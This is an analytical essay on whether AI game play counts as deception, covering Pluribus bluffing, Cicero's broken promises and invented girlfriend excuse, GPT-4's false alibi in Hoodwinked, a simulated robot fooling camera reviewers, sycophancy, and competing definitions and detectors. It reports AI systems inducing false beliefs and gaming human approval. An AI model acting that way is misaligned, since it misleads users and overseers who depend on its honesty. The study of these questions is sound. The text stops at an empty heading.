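# Does deception allowed by a game's rules count as deception? The dispute over AI bluffing

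## What do poker and Diplomacy programs do that gets called deception?

Several artificial intelligence (AI) programs win games partly by giving other players a false impression. Poker programs bet heavily on weak cards. Cicero, a program that Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy, promised other players help and then sided against them. The rules of both games allow this, and researchers disagree on whether it is deception. Some use the word for any behaviour that regularly produces false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth. Others reserve it for agents with beliefs and intentions. Still others hold that a bluff does not wrong people who join a bluffing game, or does not deceive them at all.

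The disagreement matters for regulation. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) listed poker and Diplomacy programs among the AI systems that have learned to deceive people, and argued from that list that regulators should class systems capable of deception as high risk or as an unacceptable risk. Anyone who considers a poker bluff good play rather than deception would take the poker programs off the list.

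### Pluribus and the bet on a weak hand

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards, shares up to five more with the table, and may bet everything at any point. Brown and Sandholm (2019) computed its basic strategy by having it play against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, the program calculated how much better the alternative actions would have done, then made the most beneficial ones more likely in future hands. It used no records of human games, so it had no human examples of bluffing to copy. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets), with a standard error of 2.5.

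Such a program bluffs so that opponents will sometimes call when it has a strong hand. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents who notice will fold every time, and the hand earns only the chips already in the pot. Suppose the pot holds P chips, the final bet is B, and a player whose bet is called always loses with a bluff and always wins with a strong hand. An opponent who calls risks B to win P + B, so calling is profitable when the chance of a bluff is greater than B/(P + 2B), or one third for a bet the size of the pot. Opponents do better by folding if the player bluffs less often than this, and by calling if the player bluffs more often. At exactly this rate, they do equally well either way. Facebook AI, which developed the program with Carnegie Mellon University, similarly said that an occasional bluff can work, while constant bluffing is predictable and expensive.

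Before Pluribus acts, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could hold and balances those choices so that its bets do not give its cards away. It then plays the action for its actual hand. It does not adapt this strategy to its opponents' habits.

*Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes a hand in which Pluribus held an ace and a two. It bet $800 into a pot of $800, then $2,400 on the next card, and the professional Linus Loeliger called both times. The last card left Pluribus with a very weak hand, and it bet its remaining $6,550. Loeliger folded a pair of kings, which would have won. The pot held about $7,200 before that bet, so by the formula above, calling made sense only if he thought the chance of a bluff was more than roughly 32 per cent.

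Noam Brown told Hernandez that people think of bluffing as a human skill of looking into the other person's eyes, when it is "really about math". According to Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, the program sees bluffing as a way to make an opponent fold, not as a lie. That wording is the reporter's, though the idea is often credited to Brown. Brown's co-author Tuomas Sandholm spoke more readily of deception when describing a player's opponents, telling Hernandez that a poker player has to consider whether an adversary is trying to deceive. The mathematics explains how Pluribus arrives at a bluff, but not what the bluff does to Loeliger.

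### Cicero and the broken promise

Diplomacy raises the same problem through what players say to each other. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then all of them submit their orders at once. A unit seldom gets far without support from another player's units, so everyone needs allies whom they must eventually beat. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) states that all agreements are non-binding. Players may say anything they wish, according to The Diplomatic Pouch's *Introduction to Diplomacy*, and the rulebook from Wizards of the Coast advertises a game of "promises kept, and promises broken".

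Meta entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero played 40 games and sent 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents, and it finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero combines a language model with a planning program. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict each player's moves, then chooses Cicero's best moves in response. It gives the language model an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is addressing, and the language model writes a message to fit. Meta's team trained the language model on past human messages labelled with the moves they implied. The labels came from a predictor trained only on exchanges in which the players seemed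 to have told the truth about their orders. In play, the intent for the current turn was the move Cicero planned to make, a choice that the team said "maximizes Cicero's honesty". In a test of 126 situations, expert players judged about 93 per cent of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model without the board or the intents. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero had been "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

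The constraint was narrower than that phrase suggests, since it covered only moves. For later turns, the intents came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year did not have to match any plan of Cicero's. The planner also recomputed its intent whenever Cicero sent or received a message, so a sentence could be accurate when sent and out of date a minute later. A separate filter removed messages that would have hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one telling a victim where the attack would fall.

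Park and colleagues examined the game records and found conduct that Meta's paper had not mentioned. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved in there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. Whether Cicero had instead changed its plan between messages is disputed.

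Other agreements did not last. As France, Cicero accepted a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia. When that player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first.

In the oddest episode, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. An intent consists of moves, so the mechanism that kept Cicero's messages consistent with its plans did not constrain statements unrelated to the game.

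### How often Cicero misled people

Park and colleagues chose these episodes because they were striking. The North Sea promise and the demilitarised zone come from a single game, which Cicero won with more than twice the territory of the runner-up. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured the rate of broken commitments instead. They ran 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, with people filling 69 places in all, and told the players beforehand that a computer was taking part. A program translated each message into the moves it committed the sender to. A commitment counted as broken if a promised move was missing from the sender's final orders.

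| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to each other. But the players marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other humans. They were poor judges, correctly spotting only five lies in the messages between humans.

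These rates are rough. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked their detector by hand, only 51 per cent of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71 per cent of those that existed. It checks single moves, so it misses a false promise of alliance and could easily miss a conditional promise like Cicero's offer to defend England. It also flags players who honestly changed plans and forgot to mention it. Wongkamjan and colleagues call this deception even without deceptive intent, because the listener still ends up with a false belief. Even so, given these rates, it is hard to call Cicero unusually treacherous by the standards of the game.

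Park and colleagues wrote that repeated deception helped the Diplomacy program Cicero win by a wide margin. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games, with some able to send messages and some not. The best form of messaging added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Most of Cicero's strength therefore seems to come from its moves, although human opponents may respond to messages in ways that copies of Cicero do not.

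### A language model with an alibi

Pluribus and Cicero can each play only one game. General-purpose language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can attempt almost any task described in words, also mislead other players when a game calls for it. Park and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by their co-author Aidan O'Gara that used a text game called *Hoodwinked*. The players are locked in a house, and one of them is secretly assigned to kill the rest. After each death the survivors discuss who did it and vote to banish somebody, so the killer has to lie to win.

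OpenAI's GPT models often killed a player when alone with them in a room, then denied it in the discussion that followed. In one game, when a witness accused GPT-4, which was playing a character called Lena, it answered that it had been in the bathroom the whole time and that the witness was trying to frame it. The larger models killed more often and were better at talking the group out of a banishment. Unlike Cicero's promises, which might have been broken only because its plans changed, these denials were false when the models made them.

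### Lie, bluff and deception

These cases differ in kind as well as in degree, but people don't distinguish the kinds in everyday speech. According to the most widely accepted definition, which the philosopher James Mahon gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Lena's alibi has the outward form of a lie, but a bet of $6,550 cannot be a lie because it is not a statement.

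A bluff is a move or message that suggests a stronger position than the player has, made to gain from the other player's response. Players can bluff with chips or words. A bluff is still a bluff if the opponent calls, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Deception, however, has to succeed. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A householder who lures a thief by packing a bag in plain view, as if leaving, deceives the thief without saying anything. A traveller can even deceive a suspicious listener by telling the truth and expecting not to be believed. A successful bluff can therefore be deception without being a lie.

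Thomas Carson's version of the definition, which Mahon also sets out, changes one clause. Deceivers must still intentionally give someone a false belief, but they no longer have to think the belief false, as long as they don't hold it themselves. This version covers a man who persuades a friend that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. The change matters more for machines than for people, because a program with no beliefs would automatically meet Carson's last clause, and only the word "intentionally" could keep it from counting as a deceiver when it caused a false belief. Carson also gives a stricter version, in which the deceiver must know or believe that *p* is false, and the program would fail both that requirement and the requirement of intention. Some philosophers allow that one can deceive by accident, though many prefer to call that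 misleading.

Each case can be disputed under these definitions. Loeliger's fold does not prove that he believed anything false. He could have put the chance of a bluff at, say, 25 per cent and still have been right to fold his kings. England's player, by contrast, seems to have trusted Cicero's promise. Nobody knows whether the player who heard about the girlfriend believed she existed.

Intention is harder to identify. Pluribus works out what it would do with every possible hand before acting on the one it holds, and Cicero kept its plans only until the next message. It is also unclear whether either system believed anything contrary to what it conveyed. Pluribus at least uses its own cards in its calculations, but nothing in Cicero's published design tracks whether it has a girlfriend. The human players had also agreed to the rules. The professionals who faced Pluribus chose a game in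 which everyone bluffs, and Cicero's opponents chose one in which promises are not binding, though Meta had not told Cicero's opponents that one of the players was a machine.

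## Does deception require belief and intent, or only a pattern that produces false beliefs?

Because it is unclear whether programs like Pluribus and Cicero have beliefs or intentions, some researchers define deception only by the usual effects of a system's behaviour. Others keep belief and intent in the definition but define both by how the system would act in different circumstances. The two definitions give the same result in more cases than their wording suggests, and differ mainly over systems that spread errors without aiming to influence what anyone believes.

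### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve something other than truth. A system meets this definition if its behaviour regularly creates false beliefs because training or design steered it towards another outcome, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, even if it doesn't want anyone to believe a falsehood.

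They chose this definition because they are concerned with risk, which depends on behaviour. A program that regularly misleads people can help a fraudster or get past a safety test whether or not it has beliefs. So they ask whether its conduct would count as deceptive in a human. Answering that still requires considering some mental states, since people judge one another deceptive partly by what the speaker knew and meant. Someone who repeats a medical myth in good faith, for example, is mistaken rather than deceptive.

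In their 2023 preprint, Park and colleagues nevertheless counted it as deception when language models repeat such myths. A model that learns to imitate human text will reproduce common errors, such as the claim that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis, and it does so in pursuit of imitation rather than truth. They also counted sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whether or not they are right. A sycophantic chatbot at least fits its answer to the listener. Repeating the knuckle myth looks more like plain error, although Park and colleagues cite evidence that models give more of these wrong answers to users who seem less educated.

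The version that Park and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024 is more cautious. They dropped imitation from their list of forms of deception, and conceded that some readers would not count sycophancy, because the system may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs. They also admitted that "systematic" is subjective, and offered the definition "more as a guide than a consistently applicable standard". A guide is enough for collecting cases to study, but Park and colleagues still want strict regulation of any system capable of these behaviours, and a regulator would need to know how regularly a system must produce false beliefs to count as deceptive.

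The definition is most useful where discussing minds would only confuse the analysis. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp a ball, rewarding it when human reviewers approved of what they saw through a camera. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to have grasped the ball without ever touching it. Training had rewarded a movement that misled the reviewers, though the robot had no awareness of them.

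Researchers at British universities disagreed over whether leaving intent out of the definition was a strength. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, a set of comments for journalists from May 2024, Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds praised the definition for avoiding anthropomorphism and found it convincing that, under that definition, poker and Diplomacy programs can behave deceptively. Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham questioned whether the systems had acted "intentionally", meaning with conscious awareness, since in most of the examples a human programmer had set the goal and the system had learned to maximise its reward. Sellahewa's standard is stricter than the traditional definition, which requires intention but doesn't mention consciousness.

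### Lies without belief

In *Truthful AI* (2021), published two years before the preprint, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defined an AI lie without reference to belief. They note that a human lie is usually an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. They call an AI system's false statement a lie if some process has strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. They argue that the harm does not depend on whether the system believes what it says.

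They also suggest making this more precise by considering many slightly different worlds, in which the facts and what would benefit the speaker both vary. A statement is a lie in their sense if it depends closely on what would benefit the speaker and hardly at all on the facts. A sales chatbot that calls every coat waterproof because this sells coats would be lying, whatever it believes. A model that repeats the knuckle myth would not be lying, because the myth comes from its training text and doesn't serve any purpose of the model's.

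Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. They would rather regulators enforce truthfulness, because checking honesty requires a way to read a system's beliefs, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie freely could build one too opaque to read. Responsibility can also be hard to assign within a large system, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false. An honesty rule creates an incentive for delusion, because a system that gains by stating a falsehood can obey the rule by coming to believe it.

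Checking statements against the facts avoids these problems, but the facts are not always known. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could have recognised as such. The standard covers only statements, so it could apply to Cicero's remark about its girlfriend but not to Pluribus's bet.

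### Belief and intent as tests of behaviour

In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) required both belief and intent for deception. They started from Carson's definition, on which a deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They defined both mental states by behaviour to avoid deciding whether AI systems have minds. A structural causal game is a diagram of the chance events, decisions and payoffs in a game, with arrows showing what influences what and what each player can see. The diagram can be used to work out what a player would have done if something had been different.

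On their definition, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition φ if:

1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes φ, and φ is false;
3. the signaller does not believe φ.

They define belief as acceptance. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had known φ was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning that it would have chosen a different action if the effect had been guaranteed either way.

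Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats. The target sees this move, then attacks or stays away. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the target stays away, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

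| Signaller's type | Defends, target stays away | Retreats, target attacks | Retreats, target stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. A target that sees a defence can expect 0.9 from staying away and 0.1 from attacking, so it stays away.

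Now suppose the signaller is weak. It would retreat and score 3 if the target were certain to stay away. It defends only to prevent an attack, so it intends the target's decision to stay away. The target does stay away, as it would if it could see that the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it could see that the signaller was weak. By the acceptance test, the target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it defends either way and so its behaviour does not depend on its strength.

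By the same test, the signaller does not believe that it is weak either, even though it can see that it is. The choice of Carson's definition therefore matters, because the traditional definition requires the deceiver to know or believe that φ is false, and this signaller has no such belief if belief means acceptance.

Strong and weak signallers both defend, so the target learns nothing from a defence, and its credence that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9, which is correct. The target would have stayed away even without a signal. By defending, the weak signaller only withholds what a retreat would have revealed. The same equilibrium exists whenever the signaller is more likely to be strong than weak, so a target that put the chance of weakness at 40 per cent would still count as believing the signaller strong.

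Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the right notion of belief for agents with a reason to influence each other's behaviour. The signaller needs the target to stay away, whatever degree of belief leads it to do so. Loeliger's fold against Pluribus fits this account. He folded, as he would have if he had known that Pluribus held the better hand, and he would presumably have called if he had known about the bluff. By the acceptance test, he falsely believed that Pluribus held the better hand, even if he thought a bluff quite likely. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would.

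*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game in which the signal does change the target's credence. The signaller sees a number drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2, then names a number to the target, who bets on which one was drawn. Usually the signaller gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong one. If it names the true number except on those occasions, the target still does best to bet on the named number, because its credence in that number rises from one third to 0.9. When the signaller names a wrong number, the target therefore becomes far more confident in that wrong number. Ward and colleagues' definition treats this case and the war game alike.

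Because the definition refers only to behaviour, Sahbane and colleagues could write a program that checks a strategy for deception by going through every possible state of a small game. When they used it to block deceptive strategies during training, the signaller learned to play honestly in both games. They also tried training the signaller as though it could not influence the target. That worked in the war game, but in the number game the signaller had nothing to learn, because helping the target also requires influencing it.

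Ward and colleagues use two cases of innocent misleading to show what their conditions exclude. In the first, a submarine sends another the true location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The sender meant to influence where the other submarine went, but not to give it a false belief, so this is not deception. In the second case, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to believe the call but believes it too, so the third condition fails. Park and colleagues' definition would presumably also exclude both cases, since the submarine and the umpire are trying to convey the truth.

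The robot hand shows how close the definitions are. If the reviewers had approved of everything, training would not have taught the robot to block the camera. The reviewers accepted that it had grasped the ball, and its movement did not depend on whether it had. If the trained robot counts as an agent, it arguably meets all three of Ward and colleagues' conditions without having a mind in any ordinary sense. A model that repeats the knuckle myth does not meet them, because nothing suggests that it does so to change what anyone does. For Ward and colleagues, the effect on the target has to explain the behaviour, whereas Park and colleagues accept any explanation other than the pursuit of truth. Both definitions therefore depend on why a system behaves as it does, and Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not always reveal this.

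### Separating deception from error

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, tried to make the functional approach more exact. They define a signal as deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the signaller, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the signaller's own. They say this grounds deception in effects "regardless of mental-state analogues", but applying the last condition requires deciding what the signaller believes. Their definition also allows the receiver's belief to be true, although they elsewhere describe deception as producing false beliefs. A mistaken system that accidentally led someone to the truth could therefore count as deceptive.

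Chen and colleagues' account of error is more helpful. A language model that invents a reference because it lacks the real one is hallucinating, or producing fluent but unfounded output. They would call a false output deceptive if it becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. Researchers can test for all three, which makes "systematic" more precise than it is in Park and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues count both poker bluffs and sycophancy as deception, but they describe a bluff as "deliberately" exaggerating one's capabilities, which reintroduces intent. They regard accounts based on intention as complementary to their own.

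Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that purely behavioural definitions still confuse deception with error. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, when it does not. The model represents this claim internally as true, repeats it to a user, and cites a forum post when the user asks for a source. If the model's goal is approval, and convincing the user helps to win it, the user's false belief serves that goal even though the model asserted only what it represented as true.

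Thormann's remedy is to require simpler versions of belief and desire. These are internal states that can combine in different ways to produce different behaviour. Together, they cause the system to act in ways that tend to bring about what it "desires" if what it "believes" is true. Even a thermostat has them, though only about temperatures. To deceive strategically, a system must represent a proposition as false, "desire" that someone believe it, and act because it represents its action as producing that belief.

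A thermostat cannot do this, and neither could the robot that was unaware of its reviewers. Thormann suggests that a program trained on a game could, if training gave it internal states that tracked what each move would lead an opponent to believe and triggered a move when that belief improved the program's chances. Pluribus probably does not fit this description, because it balances its bets across all the hands it could hold rather than choosing a bet for the belief it will give a particular opponent.

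### Did Cicero lie or change its mind?

The dispute over Cicero is about what it was planning when it made its promises. According to Park and colleagues, Mike Lewis of Meta's team wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", because all its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time. On that reading, Cicero broke a promise only when its plan changed after it had made the promise.

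Park and colleagues replied that this could not explain the North Sea episode, because Cicero made its plan with Germany first. Their 2024 article describes the promise to England differently but draws the same conclusion. There, Cicero told England that it would support a move from the North Sea to Belgium, reported back to Germany once England was convinced, and then attacked England in Belgium.

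Given the order of events, a person is unlikely to have changed their mind, but Cicero may have. Its planner recalculated after every message, so it could have planned the attack with Germany, switched to supporting England while writing to England, and switched back a message later. Checking whether this happened would require seeing the plan behind each message, not just the conversation.

Even if Lewis was right, that would be a weak defence. A promise is useful only if it still holds after the conversation ends, and a plan that may change with the next message is hardly an intention to keep a promise. People who change their plans can also warn those relying on them, but Cicero's message filter made such warnings less likely.

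Park and colleagues define an honest promise too strictly. They require the speaker to mean it at the time and also to keep it. Under the second requirement, anyone who withdrew from an agreement for good reason and with fair notice would be dishonest. Cicero broke its agreement on a demilitarised zone, but this does not show that the agreement was false when Cicero made it.

The definitions give different answers about the promise to England. Under Evans and colleagues' definition, it was probably not a lie, because Meta had worked hard to make Cicero's messages match its plans. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, England's player had a false belief, but the other two conditions are harder to establish. The language model wrote messages to fit moves that the planner had already chosen, so Cicero may not have made the promise to influence England. And if the plan matched the promise when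 Cicero sent it but not when England acted on it, the answer depends on which moment counts. The war game does not settle this, because each player decides only once.

Chen and colleagues call it sustained deception when a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth in a way that benefits the signaller. On that view, Cicero could have deceived England by not correcting a promise after dropping the plan it was based on, even if the promise was accurate at first.

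Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London looked for intent in the people behind an AI system. In the Science Media Centre comments, Chavez Heras objected that Park and colleagues admit it is unclear whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, then treat them as though they did. Chavez Heras argued that the people who set a system's goals are part of the system and share responsibility for what it does, and asked which was more deceptive, a program trained to excel at Diplomacy or the company that tried to persuade people the program would not lie to win.

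## Can a language model have the beliefs and intentions that deception may require?

Playing the killer Lena in *Hoodwinked*, GPT-4 said that it had been in the bathroom the whole time. This was a lie in the traditional sense only if the model believed the statement was false and intended the other players to accept it. Ward and colleagues settle such cases by treating whatever a system acts on as its belief, and Evans and colleagues define AI lies without mentioning belief. Philosophers use other tests for whether a language model really believes anything, and a model may pass some and fail others.

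### Beliefs as explanations of behaviour

Park and colleagues leave belief out of their definition of deception, but they argue in an appendix that today's AI systems may have beliefs and goals. They start from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. For example, mammals and octopuses both feel pain despite having very different brains.

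Dispositionalists identify beliefs and desires by how someone is inclined to act. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, people desire something if they are inclined to do what would bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they are inclined to do what would get them what they want if it were true. Each definition depends on the other, so a single action reveals little. A model's denial of the murder, for example, is weak evidence because an innocent player would also have denied it. Models in the killer's role often killed when alone with someone and denied it in front of the group, which is better evidence. A belief about who the killer was, together with a desire to avoid banishment, would explain both actions.

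Park and colleagues argue that if beliefs and goals explain a system's behaviour well, this is evidence that it has them. One of their examples is weak. They say Cicero mentioned a girlfriend to excuse its absence because it had the goal of winning the other players' trust. But a language model trained on many people's excuses for being away could produce the same sentence without any such goal.

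*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) considers behaviour that is harder to explain without beliefs and intentions. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the receiving side. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, divide a large task into steps, test their work and revise plans that fail. It is natural to describe them as believing things about the code and intending to finish the job. However, the user supplies the goal, and the agents often start each session with no memory of the last.

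Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious objection. A small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They reply that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give varying answers because it does not always say what it believes. The second reply assumes that the model can lie, so it can't show that the model has the beliefs that lying requires. The first reply is enough for *Hoodwinked*, because a killer needs to keep its beliefs and aims only until the game ends.

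### Beliefs as states inside the network

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor think having beliefs and desires takes more than the right behaviour. For Fodor, a system must have internal states that can be true or false and that have effects. These states must largely follow the patterns of everyday psychology, in which people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. On this view, for Lena's alibi to be a lie, GPT-4 would need a state that represented Lena as the killer and helped produce the denial.

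Researchers look for such states with probes, small programs that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Their probes predicted from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they left all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the model played those games as well as the others, so it had not just memorised games. Other researchers have suggested that its moves come from thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein still conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether this amounts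 to belief.

Not every representation is a belief. Someone who imagines a burglar downstairs represents a burglar without believing there is one. Beliefs have truth as their standard, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false daydream is not. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that language models represent things and asks whether any of their representations has this standard.

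Goldstein and Levinstein consider a stricter requirement, that a model mark sentences internally as true or false and use the mark to decide what to write. Some researchers say that their probes have found such a distinction. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued elsewhere that these studies are flawed and that the evidence on whether models have beliefs is inconclusive. A probe trained on true and false sentences may detect another difference between them, such as how often people write them. Even if the probe does detect truth, the model may not use that information when it writes.

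A language model might also deceive without having any internal state common to all its deceptions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which a player moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. A chess program may use this tactic so often that opponents learn to expect it, although no part of the program represents the tactic and each move comes from a fresh search through possible continuations. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work exactly like the chess program. If a model did lack a common state, a dispositionalist could still say that it deceives, while a representationalist would have to find beliefs and desires elsewhere in the network or deny that it deceives.

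### Whether a language model can assert anything

Some critics deny that language models understand the words they produce. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" because they learn to predict the next word from text alone, without any contact with the physical world. In an earlier thought experiment, Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a brilliant octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people at either end. When one of them describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a catapult is.

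Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, and that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. The objection is also weaker for a text game like *Hoodwinked*, because the house exists only in words and a human player can't see anything of it that a text-only model would miss.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) goes further, stating that current AI systems can neither lie nor con. A liar must know the truth and depart from it, whereas a language model, on this account, only reproduces formal relationships between words. Othello-GPT counts against that description because it learned from sequences of moves to track a board it was never shown, though tracking a board is still far from knowing that one is lying.

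A narrower objection is that if assertion requires an intention, a system without intentions cannot assert anything, and so cannot lie in the usual sense. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies that people could call a model's output "quasi-assertion" and still learn from it as they do from human speech. An airport announcement is just as informative when a computer makes it. This is a good reply about knowledge, since a traveller only needs the announcement to be reliable, but it helps less with lying, which is defined partly by the speaker's state of mind.

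Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he defines quasi-belief the way some philosophers define belief itself, by how well it accounts for behaviour. But he offers the definition as a useful stipulation and does not claim that it captures real belief. GPT-4 could then have quasi-lied about the bathroom, but it remains open whether quasi-lying is lying.

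### Playing the impostor

In a game like *Hoodwinked*, the model also has instructions to play a killer, and people who voice a villain do not share the villain's intentions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that everything a chatbot says is role play. The underlying network produces a plausible continuation of a text that describes a character, such as a helpful assistant or a crooked salesman. On this view, the network has no beliefs or aims, though the character may appear to have them.

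They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates its last reply, it may reveal a different object. Lena's secret is different because the game had already decided who the killer was, so the model only had to use a fact it had been given, rather than remember a private choice.

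Shanahan and colleagues still distinguish several ways in which a chatbot can say something false. If it is making things up, its answers will vary widely when someone asks it to try again. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may keep saying that France are the champions, as a person might in good faith. A model playing a deceptive character may also be consistent with any one listener, but it must adapt its story to what each listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer lies to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know, so someone who plays both buyers can expose it.

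It is then unclear who intends to deceive the other players. Lena does, but only as a character, the way Iago intends to deceive Othello. The game's designer wanted a killer who lies, but was not trying to convince anyone that Lena was in the bathroom. On Shanahan and colleagues' account, nobody literally has the intention. Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the model or the hardware. Such an entity could have at least a quasi-intention to deceive while the game lasted.

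Role play does not by itself rule out a real intention to deceive. An undercover police officer also plays a character, but has their own reasons for using it to deceive people. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a language model has such reasons of its own, but their argument mainly concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text. They say it is unclear how far the argument holds for models trained further with rewards, because that training may blur the distinction between the network and its characters. GPT-4 had received that further training, so their argument does not settle Lena's case.

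Park and colleagues reply that role play hardly changes the problem, because AI systems can learn to adopt deceptive roles, sometimes unexpectedly, and cause harm in them. Shanahan and colleagues agree about the harm, writing that someone tricked into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a part. The risk of harm is a sound reason to monitor models, but it does not show that anyone intended the deception. Park and colleagues' argument also applies most clearly when a model adopts a deceptive role that nobody gave it, whereas in *Hoodwinked* the rules assign the role.

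### Asking the same question under pressure

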